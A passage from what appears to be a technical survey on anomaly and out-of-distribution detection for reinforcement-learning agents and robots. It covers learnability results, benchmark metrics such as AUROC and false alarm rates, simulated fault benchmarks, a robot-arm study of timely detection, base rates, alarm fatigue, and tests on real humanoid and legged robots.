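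Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the amount of data needed vary from one situation to another. An absence of overlap between normal and anomalous data is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if every anomaly lies more than some known distance τ from all normal data. The algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a recorded normal one. It misses no anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the recorded inputs cover more of the normal region.

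This is the nearest-neighbour detector from the discussion of distance, with a threshold based on an assumption about anomalies. For the heavy box, the assumption fails if the detector compares only single frames, since they look normal. It can hold if the detector also compares the outcome of a push. If every push has the same strength and moves a normal box 2 cm, a box more than twice as heavy moves less than 1 cm. With τ set to 1 cm, the detector would catch every such box but would miss one only 20% heavier than normal. This is more useful than a detection rate for unspecified anomalies, because an engineer can check whether the dangerous boxes are all more than twice as heavy as a normal one.

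### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors do not measure unfamiliarity at all. It examines detectors built on image classifiers. Some measure how unusual the classifier's internal features are, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution than the training images.

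Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance on its features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. In the team's tests on larger classifiers, detectors based on uncertainty did little better and missed more than 60% of anomalous images on average at a 5% false alarm rate. Some normal images also produced high uncertainty because they showed several objects.

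Li and colleagues tested how much of the failure was avoidable by training a simple classifier on the same features, using examples of both normal and anomalous images. Where this classifier still made errors, the features lacked the information needed to tell the two apart. Part of the gap between it and the ordinary detectors came from irrelevant features. Choosing the best feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that suited one kind of anomaly made the detector worse at detecting other kinds.

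Modelling the normal data directly has the same problem. In one of their examples, normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal readings ranks a random anomaly as less probable than a random normal reading 86% of the time. A deliberately wrong model, in which higher readings are always less probable, does so 92% of the time. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the perfect model would still score 86%, but the wrong one would score 8%. The best detector therefore depends on where the anomalies are, although the perfect model is the safer choice when their location is unknown.

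Most of the experiments use images, so the results do not necessarily carry over to RL. They apply most directly to detectors that use the policy network's own features. A dynamics model retains more information because it has to predict the whole next state.

One reply is that some of the worst failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports that a detector for scanned documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as anomalies, although the training data included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the score rose to 0.911. But in 19 clean settings, no detector without labelled anomalies matched a classifier that had them, which scored between 0.87 and 1.00.

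Others agree that the question is wrong but disagree about which one should replace it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is new. They found that tests of novelty detection do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) takes the same position for vision-based aircraft landing. Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely it will operate. For robots, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that detectors of unfamiliar features performed very unevenly, and suggests that successful runs can look unfamiliar too.

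This is a better target for safety, but it does not restore the guarantee. Without examples of the errors or assumptions about them, nobody can bound how many the monitor will miss. Li and colleagues propose deciding first whether the system should detect a change or cope with it. A car that can drive safely in light fog is more useful than one that stops whenever it detects fog. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, training a classifier to be uncertain about unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable ones by more than 10%.

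The criticism is right about universal guarantees, but it does not show that detectors are useless. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real anomalies tend to be well separated from normal data. This is an empirical claim that the theorems neither prove nor disprove.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To test the claim, the developers could freeze the detector and its threshold, then have several outside teams create faults without revealing them to the developers or one another. If the detection rate on one team's faults predicted the rate on another's, that would support the idea that harmful anomalies share some structure. If the rate dropped sharply from one team's faults to another's, Li and colleagues would have the stronger case.

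For each kind of fault the detector missed, the developers could then train a classifier on examples of it, as Li and colleagues did. If the classifier also failed despite ample data, detecting the fault would probably require different features or another sensor. If it succeeded, the inputs contained the information needed to detect the fault, and the detector failed to use it.

A claim about the detection rate requires only a modest sample of faults. If the detector catches all of 59 independently drawn faults, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of faults from that source. It is harder to ensure that the test faults come from the same source as those in deployment. Logs of real incidents are the most direct evidence of this, provided they include incidents in which the detector raised no alarm.

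## What benchmark detection scores measure

Researchers who compare detectors for RL agents mostly create the incidents themselves, in a simulator. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that others can repeat. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, the agent lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy and freeze it. The lander's policy reads eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none.
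2. Record 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps and fit every detector to them.
3. Inject a fault at a known moment. Here each fault starts at step 166 and lasts for the remaining 334 steps.
4. Have each detector give every step an anomaly score.
5. Compare the scores of faulty steps with those of normal steps.

The benchmark includes nine types of fault, with 20 flights for each. Five corrupt the readings in a finished recording: random noise, readings that drop to zero, readings in the wrong order, a sudden shift in all readings, and a delay. The other four act on the lander during the flight. In one, an engine command gets stuck. In the other three, the lander moves too far in each step, either throughout the flight, only while the main engine fires, or by an amount that grows slowly.

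### AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection

Suppose a detector gives four normal steps the scores 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four faulty steps the scores 4, 6, 7 and 8. AUROC is the share of the 16 possible pairs in which the faulty step has the higher score, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(z_{\text{faulty}} > z_{\text{normal}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(z_{\text{faulty}} = z_{\text{normal}})$$

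Only the faulty 4 and the normal 5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

To find the false alarm rate at 95% detection, the tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the faulty steps, then calculates the share of normal steps that also score above it. With only four faulty steps, the detector has to catch all of them, so the threshold is just below 4. One of the four normal scores is higher than that, which gives a false alarm rate of 25%. A detector that guesses would have a rate of about 95%.

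Papers usually call this figure "FPR at 95% TPR", but the label has two meanings. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts anomalies as the positive class, as in the example. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, counts normal data as the positive class, so its figure is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal cases. A value of 0.2 in that study means that the detector misses 20% of anomalies, not that it raises false alarms in 20% of normal cases.

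Neither measure gives an engineer a threshold to use. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score in a set of normal recordings, and one recording contains a 9, the detector in the example will miss all four faulty steps despite its AUROC of 0.94. The 95% measure uses a threshold, but the tester sets it from the scores of the faults, which the engineer doesn't have before deployment. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise researchers for paying so little attention to the threshold and propose a measure that penalises detectors whose normal and anomalous scores lie close together.

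Neither measure depends on when the high scores occur. Suppose that 50 of the 100 steps after a fault score higher than any normal step, and the other 50 look normal. The AUROC is 0.75 whichever half comes first. If the high scores come first, the detector can raise an alarm at once, but if they come last, the alarm is 50 steps late.

### The 2021 benchmarks

Two early benchmarks for RL agents used opposite rules for choosing faults. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested seven simulated tasks with eight kinds of fault, including dead sensors, wind and altered gravity. It avoided faults that make the agent fall or crash almost immediately, because these are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of simple tasks,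 often by a factor of up to ten, and kept the versions in which the trained policy failed. It reported each method's best results. In a pole-balancing task, one method reached an AUROC of 0.993 with a pole four times the normal length, but only 0.833 under ten times normal gravity.

Danesh and Fern also measured false alarms and how long their detectors took to raise an alarm after a fault. The detectors raised alarms in roughly 10% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use. Frequent false alarms also make short delays easy to achieve. In the pole-balancing task, the detectors raised false alarms in 18% of normal steps on average and took between six and seven steps to raise an alarm after a fault. A program that raised alarms at random in 18% of steps would take between five and six. The comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to cluster,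 but it shows that delays are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

### Noise that is correlated over time

By 2024, PEDM, the detector that compares each new state with the predictions of five networks, had the best results on such benchmarks. Nasvytis and colleagues suspected that the choice of faults was part of the reason. The benchmarks used noise that was independent from step to step, or lasting changes such as different gravity, and a detector can often find either kind by looking at single steps.

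DEXTER's developers tested detectors by changing only the correlation of the noise, at three noise levels that reduced the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. DEXTER, which analyses windows of ten steps, did best in 30 of 32 tests.

The order reversed on severe faults of the older kind. In the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on these faults, and DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Which detector scores higher therefore depends on which faults the tester injects.

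Nasvytis and colleagues also pointed out that AUROC provides no rule for raising an alarm, so they measured detection time as well. In one test, a strong constant force acted on a simulated arm. PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but with an alarm rule based on cumulative sums it took 200.8 steps on average to detect the fault. An undetected fault counted as about 201 steps, so PEDM almost never raised an alarm. DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.69, but it took 55 steps.

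Aljaafari and colleagues found that their two-statistic detector, DEEDEE, largely matched DEXTER on correlated noise. They ask whether DEEDEE can distinguish between kinds of noise or mainly detects that noise has appeared, but they report only AUROC, which can't answer this question.

When a very simple detector scores well on a benchmark, the benchmark may be easier than it looks. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) describes an extreme case from outside RL. A complex neural network had achieved an accuracy above 0.90 on part of a widely used Yahoo dataset, and a single line of code could reproduce much of that result.

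### High scores and late alarms

*OOD-RL-Bench* measures ranking, false alarms and delay on the same flights. The table gives averages over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334 if there is no alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
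| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM ranked first by AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its average delay of 271.9 steps reflects both late alarms and missing ones. If every alarm it raised had come immediately, that average would mean it raised no alarm in 81% of flights. For the fault that acts only while the main engine fires, its average delay was the full 334 steps.

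Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the threshold. They set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. After a fault, PEDM's scores were often higher than at the same point in a normal flight, which raised its AUROC, but they stayed below the threshold until late in the flight.

An engineer who chooses a detector by AUROC alone may pick a much slower one. For the fault that makes every movement too large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and a detection delay of 297 steps, while the detector based on windowed statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 and a delay of 27 steps.

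A detector can raise alarms quickly even if it is poor at recognizing faults. For the main-engine fault, the cumulative sum raised the earliest alarms, after 146 steps on average. But its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so those alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

### Comparing scores at matching times

A common way to test a detector is to count the steps before the fault in each flight as normal and the steps after it as anomalous. The table would have looked different under this test, because many detectors' scores rise even during an ordinary flight. The lander's contact with the ground, for example, is hard to predict. A detector whose score was the number of steps since launch would have a perfect AUROC of 1 in this test.

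Mittag and colleagues therefore repeat each flight without the fault, using the same random seed. They compare the score at step 300 of the faulty flight with scores from the normal flight over the same period after step 166. The step counter gives the same scores in both flights, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The correction most affected the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar stretches of flight diverge. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. As a check, the researchers took flights with no fault and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. The Lyapunov detector scored an AUROC of 0.812 on these false labels.

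Matching does not separate a fault from its consequences, because a fault that acts during the flight soon puts the lander on a different path from its normal twin. Kernel density, which measures only how unusual a state is, did best on the stuck engine command, with an AUROC of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues caution that it detected the unusual state the lander had ended up in, not the engine fault itself. Detection at that point could be too late for a safe landing.

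### The effect of severity

The designer of a benchmark also decides how severe each fault is. For the fault that enlarges the lander's movements, Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM at five levels:

| Size of each movement, compared with normal | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 28.7% |
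| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The detector, the policy and the kind of fault were the same at every severity level. The 0.927 in the main results matches the score at the most severe level. If the benchmark had used the mildest level, PEDM would have seemed only slightly better than guessing at detecting this fault. A score for "changed dynamics" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the change, and we also can't tell from the size how large a change the lander can survive.

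### Six environments and fifteen detectors

The lunar lander results come from one policy in one environment. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a larger study with fifteen detectors and six environments: the lander, a two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy, not each episode, as one independent observation. Even a thousand episodes of one policy can't show whether a detector would work with another policy.

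They also chose the severity of the faults before testing any detector, which prevented them from picking levels that would favour their own detector. For each fault and environment, they measured how much the fault changed the data, then picked five levels between about 20% and 100% of the largest change they could achieve. Fifteen of the 54 combinations of fault and environment failed the requirements, for example because a higher setting produced a smaller effect. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in readings, and a stuck actuator.

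Their detector, ACTI, compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts backwards in time. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, while the best established method, PEDM, averaged 0.917. ACTI's lead was largest for the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

The 0.958 score covers only the four faults that qualified in every environment. These were among the easier faults to detect, and the best detector for each had scored at least 0.919 in the July study. ACTI's results varied much more on faults that qualified only in some environments. It scored about 0.68 on delayed readings in both environments that allowed this test, and no detector scored above 0.65 when the pendulum's dynamics changed only for certain actions.

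ACTI's lead over PEDM may also come more from averaging its scores than from its model. Averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at the middle severity, about as much as its overall lead of 0.041. Averaging PEDM's scores in the same way would be a simple test.

When Mittag and colleagues again labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, detected faults that did not exist. A related problem affected an early trial that used one policy and did not match times. Giving the detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.010 with ten policies per environment and matched times. Together, the two changes removed almost nine tenths of the apparent gain, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

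Delays were much shorter than in July, averaging 11.1 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM. But this study used different faults. It also set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so both detectors raised false alarms in about 5% of normal steps. Random alarms at that rate would arrive after about 20 steps on average, so part of the speed comes from the low threshold.

The tests also contain equal numbers of faulty and normal scores, whereas faults in use are usually rare. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* lists AUROC's independence from how common anomalies are as an advantage. This helps researchers compare detectors, but it means AUROC doesn't show operators what share of alarms would be false when faults are rare. At 95% detection, ACTI had the lowest false alarm rate, 12.8%. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, then in a million steps it would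 catch 950 faulty ones and raise about 128,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

### The case for benchmarks

In a simulator, researchers can give every detector the same fault at the same moment, thousands of times, without damaging anything. Testing dozens of combinations of faults and machines on real robots, with ten policies for each, would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. If the researchers publish their code and random seeds, others can check the results or add a new detector.

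Benchmark results can also disprove designers' ideas about why a detector works. Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI against a version without its backward model, with the same calibration and averaging, and found that the backward model did not help. The simpler version even raised alarms about two steps sooner. They write that without this control they would have credited the wrong part of the detector for its success.

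Test methods are improving outside RL as well. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, criticises point adjustment, the practice of counting every step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. A detector that flags 1% of steps at random has a 95% chance of flagging at least one step of a 300-step anomaly, so under point adjustment it would appear to detect about 95% of the steps in such anomalies. *PaAno* drops the practice and uses a newer benchmark with corrected labels.

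A low score on a well-designed benchmark is probably more informative than a high one, which shows only that the detector can find the faults included in the benchmark. A detector that cannot find a fault in a simulator, where nothing else goes wrong, is unlikely to find it on a real robot. PEDM's poor results on correlated noise, for example, are a good reason not to rely on it alone to detect a dirty camera lens.

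### Faults nobody injected, and harm

The list contains only faults that somebody thought of. In the November study, each faulty run contained a single simulated fault, starting at a time the researchers had fixed. A real robot might have a worn joint and a dirty lens at once, and its sensors are noisy. Publishing the faults also lets developers adjust later detectors to them, even unintentionally. Mittag and colleagues recommend keeping whole families of faults secret for the final test. This shows whether a detector works on faults its developer did not expect, but not whether it works on faults the testers did not expect either.

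The scores also don't measure harm. A step counts as anomalous if it comes after the fault began, whether the lander then touches down safely or crashes. In the July study, the researchers added five of the nine faults to recordings of completed flights. The policy never received the corrupted readings, so those faults could not have caused a crash. Four of these five were also the easiest to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.997 for the best detector.

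Averaging over faults can therefore rank the less useful detector higher. Suppose that eight of nine faults are harmless and the ninth makes the lander crash. A detector with an AUROC of 1 on each harmless fault but 0.5, no better than chance, on the dangerous one averages 0.944. It ranks above a detector that scores 0.9 on all nine.

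## Whether detecting an anomaly prevents the accident

A test of whether detection prevents accidents needs faults that can cause harm, a fallback that responds to the alarm, and a check on whether the alarm came early enough. Haider and colleagues' experiment with the simulated robot arm had all three and is still the clearest such test.

### Five changes to the arm's task

Under training conditions, the arm delivered the box in 99 of 100 episodes, with no dangerous drops. Haider and colleagues then changed the task in five ways and ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes of each.

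| Change | Episodes with a delivery | Episodes with a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box placed near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Box sliding at 25 cm per second | 44 | 68 |

In total, 198 of the 500 changed episodes had a dangerous drop and 302 did not.

Three detectors learned from 100 normal episodes: a nearest-state detector, PEDM and an LSTM. The LSTM, a network with a memory, predicts the next few states and scores the error in its predictions.

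### Two ways to score the same detectors

To score detectors on the benchmark, Haider and colleagues labelled every step of a changed episode as anomalous and every step of a normal episode as normal, whether or not anything fell. They then computed each detector's AUROC.

For the safety scoring, they started from the buffer time, the number of steps between the alarm and the drop:

$$t_b = t_c - t_d$$

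t_c is the step at which the dangerous drop occurs, and t_d is the step at which the detector raises the alarm. A positive buffer time is not enough, because the fallback, which in this experiment was freezing the arm, also needs time to work. To find out how much, Haider and colleagues replayed each episode that had a drop, using the same starting conditions. They froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on until the drop no longer happened. On average, the arm had to freeze about 10 steps before the drop when the box started near the edge and 20 steps before when the box was sliding, in episodes that last only about 50 steps.

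An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in time for freezing to prevent the drop. An alarm in a changed episode without a dangerous drop counted as a false alarm. Each cell below lists results for the nearest-state detector, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order.

| Change | AUROC | Detected in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
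| Heavier box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Sliding box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.81 |

The detectors score well and almost equally on AUROC, but under the safety scoring they miss between a third and a half of the drops and raise alarms in most of the episodes that end without a drop.

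### Why the scores disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the benchmark labels show only whether somebody changed the task. An alarm in any of the 302 changed episodes without a dangerous drop is correct under the benchmark scoring but false under the safety scoring. A perfect detector of changed tasks would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on the benchmark and a false alarm rate of 100% under the safety scoring.

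Some of those alarms may not have been mistakes. The larger box led to a dangerous drop in 52 of 100 episodes, so someone who knew only that the box had doubled in size would be right to stop the arm every time. The safety scoring depends on outcomes that nobody could have known when the alarms sounded, which makes the detectors look worse than they are on the riskier changes. Criticism of the detectors is fairer for the box near the edge, which was mostly harmless. Stopping every one of those episodes would prevent at most 11 drops and lose 89 deliveries.

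Haider and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores, so a normal step has about a 1% chance of raising an alarm. If alarms at different steps were independent, about 39% of normal 50-step episodes would contain at least one. The nearest-state detector raised alarms in 40% of the heavy-box episodes that had no dangerous drop, so it may have barely responded to the extra weight.

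AUROC also does not measure whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent the accident. With the sphere, the nearest-state detector and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the drop, despite AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98. The heavy box looks normal until the arm touches it, which may leave the fallback fewer than the 19 steps it needs on average.

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of episodes, so the counts can be calculated. PEDM raised a timely alarm before 122 of the 198 drops and a false alarm in 227 of the 302 other episodes, or 75%. Freezing the arm at the start of a random 75% of all the changed episodes would have prevented about 113 drops, if freezing early works as well as freezing later. The LSTM detected 108 drops in time and the nearest-state detector 90. Under the same assumption, random freezing at their false alarm rates would have prevented about 120 and 123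 drops, respectively.

Among changed episodes, the detectors were hardly better than chance at picking out the dangerous ones in time. They could still be useful for separating changed episodes from normal ones.

### What freezing the arm can prevent

Even with perfect timing, freezing the arm could prevent only 151 of the 198 drops. It could prevent all 30 with the heavy box and 51 of 52 with the large one, but only 27 of 68 with the sliding box, because freezing the arm doesn't stop a box that is already sliding towards the edge of the table.

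The published detection rates include the other 47 drops as misses, so a perfect detector would have averaged 0.84. With the sliding box, PEDM's rate of 0.29 means it raised timely alarms before 20 of the 27 preventable drops. A perfect detector could have prevented at most seven more, but a better fallback, such as pressing the box against the table, might have prevented some of the remaining 41.

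### Later tests in simulation

The arm experiment covers one policy and one task, but *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) found a similar gap between AUROC and harm in a very different system, an RL agent trained to run a simulated electricity network. The agent faced unusual demand, weather and sensor readings. Four standard detectors, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance, identified the unusual episodes with AUROCs of 0.967 to 0.977, but their scores were poor predictors of how badly the agent would do. The rank correlation between those scores and the agent's excess violations of the network's limits was between 0.04 and 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

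The study's score measures disagreement among networks that predict the agent's future rewards and violations. Its AUROC was similar, between 0.971 and 0.986, but its correlation with excess violations was 0.46. So two detectors that recognise unusual episodes almost equally well can differ greatly in how well they recognise harmful ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* pursues the same goal by measuring novelty in the policy's internal features, so that the score responds mainly to changes likely to affect the policy.

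In the electricity network, the fallback was a conventional optimisation program. At one setting, the program took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess violations in critical states. Choosing the same share of episodes at random would have removed roughly 76%, so the detector helped. But a learned policy adds little in unusual episodes if it controls the network in only a quarter of them. A less cautious setting used the fallback in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess violations.

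The closest successor to the arm experiment is *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), which studied simulated robot arms whose policies had learned from demonstrations, not by RL. It saved the state of each episode every 8 or 10 steps, restored it, and tried different responses from the same point, for a total of 128,340 replays. One response was to let the policy continue. Another was a fixed recovery script in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back.

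One policy failed in 66 episodes. Only 14 of these had a saved point from which continuing would succeed at least about half the time. With the recovery script, the number rose to 33. But for a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response to it as well as the situation.

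Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping and starting over produced a net saving. One simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for a while, caught 88% of failures. Each catch saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset. Each needless stop lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to begin again and might fail on the next attempt. One needless stop therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. Because successes were also about six times as common as failures, the monitor could stop only 1.0% of successful attempts before it lost more than it saved, and it stopped 7.25%.

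Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have needed a false alarm rate no higher than 2.0–3.3%. Across all the monitors, standard measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 comparisons with never intervening was favourable.

Every failure in these results was an episode that ran out of time, so the only harm was delay. If a failure could crush someone's hand, a much higher false alarm rate would be worth accepting. Monitoring was also worthwhile in some tests with weakened policies, where failures were more common.

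### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

About 40% of the changed episodes in the arm experiment were dangerous. A system that is fit for use should be in danger far less often, and this makes most alarms false even if the detector is good. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 95% of dangerous runs with a 5% false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{527}$$

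In a million runs, there would be 100 dangerous ones. The detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

A test with many failures can hide how often a detector's alarms would be false when failures are rare. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports that a failure detector for robot policies flagged 80% of failing episodes with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. Failures made up 135 of the 2,772 test episodes, so about two thirds of the alarms were correct. If only one episode in 10,000 failed and the detector's rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 251 would be correct. The paper also cautions that catching nearly every failure doesn't show how often intervention was necessary.

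If the detector catches 95% of dangerous runs, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one normal run in 10,500, for half of its alarms to be correct. Conformal prediction can set a proven limit that low, but only with at least that many recorded normal runs, and raising the alarm threshold to meet the limit would make the detector miss more dangerous runs.

If a person has to respond to each alarm, false alarms also make that person less attentive. At 1,000 runs a day, the detector with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day and a real one every 10 or 11 days. People who have checked hundreds of alarms and found nothing may stop checking, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the operator checks only half of the alarms, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 47.5%. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more anomalies can therefore prevent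 fewer accidents.

An automatic fallback avoids operator fatigue, but it would interrupt more than 500 safe runs for every dangerous one it caught. Such interruptions can cause harm, as when stalled robotaxis blocked fire engines in San Francisco. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* gives the example of a drone that lands when an alarm goes off and may come down in trees or on a road. If about one in 526 needless stops caused an accident as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, the system would cause as many accidents as it could prevent.

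One remedy is a less drastic response than a full stop, such as slowing down while the system gathers more evidence. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan before deployment what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. Such a plan could treat a brief, isolated alarm differently from a persistent one.

### Tests on real robots

Simulated tests can leave out sensor noise, wear and delays that cause false alarms on a real machine. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot running policies trained by RL. The detector learned normal movement in simulation, and the researchers set its thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot. It checks the robot's internal sensors 50 times a second and raises an alarm if one reading, or the average over all readings, is too far from its expected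 value. A simpler check catches readings outside their normal range.

In 63 of the hardware test's 78 runs, the team introduced a problem such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a failed motor or a delayed signal. The other 15 were normal runs of 1 to 10 minutes, and half of the longer ones took place the day after calibration. The detector and the range check together caught 56 of the 63 problems and raised one false alarm, during a deliberately difficult 10-minute run. Three older detectors each caught 16 to 18 problems and raised two to nine false alarms.

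This is good evidence that RAPT recognises many kinds of problem on a real robot, including some that older detectors miss. The evidence about false alarms is weaker. RAPT raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, so the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, and a robot that works all day would have many normal runs.

An alarm from RAPT can make the robot stop, fall in a controlled way or recover its balance, but Munn and colleagues report how many problems RAPT caught, not how many falls or how much damage these responses prevented. They describe RAPT as a monitor, not a formal safety guarantee. It did reveal configuration errors, such as badly tuned wrist motors, before any accident happened.

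By contrast, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured harm directly in *SafeFall*. Their system, also for the Unitree G1, predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and then hands control to an RL policy trained to fall with less damage. They trained the predictor on simulated falls caused by slips, trips, pushes, delays and other faults, treating the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling and the first two thirds of each run as safe. The ambiguous period between them did not count in training.

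Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3%, peak joint torques by 78.4%, and collisions with fragile parts by 99.3%. The robot has no onboard contact-force sensors, so the force figure probably comes from simulation, although the team also tested the system on the real robot. Meng and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

SafeFall's task is easier than general anomaly detection. It recognises one kind of harm, has tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and doesn't have to determine whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous. It also doesn't prevent the fall. It only limits the damage to the robot, which doesn't make a person standing beneath it any safer.

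Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested a fallback that does not require stopping. Their four-legged robot uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. When the images become unreliable, a learned gate blocks them, and the robot walks using only its sense of its own movement. In simulation, they corrupted the images severely on five kinds of ordinary terrain and ran 100 episodes of each:

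| Version of the policy | Successful episodes per terrain |
|---|---|
| Never learned to walk without vision | 0 |
| Learned to walk without vision, but has no gate | 73–96 |
| Learned to walk without vision and has the gate | 95–100 |

Most of the gain came from learning a fallback, and the gate added less. The team covered a real robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it and reflected light from a moving mirror, and the robot kept walking.

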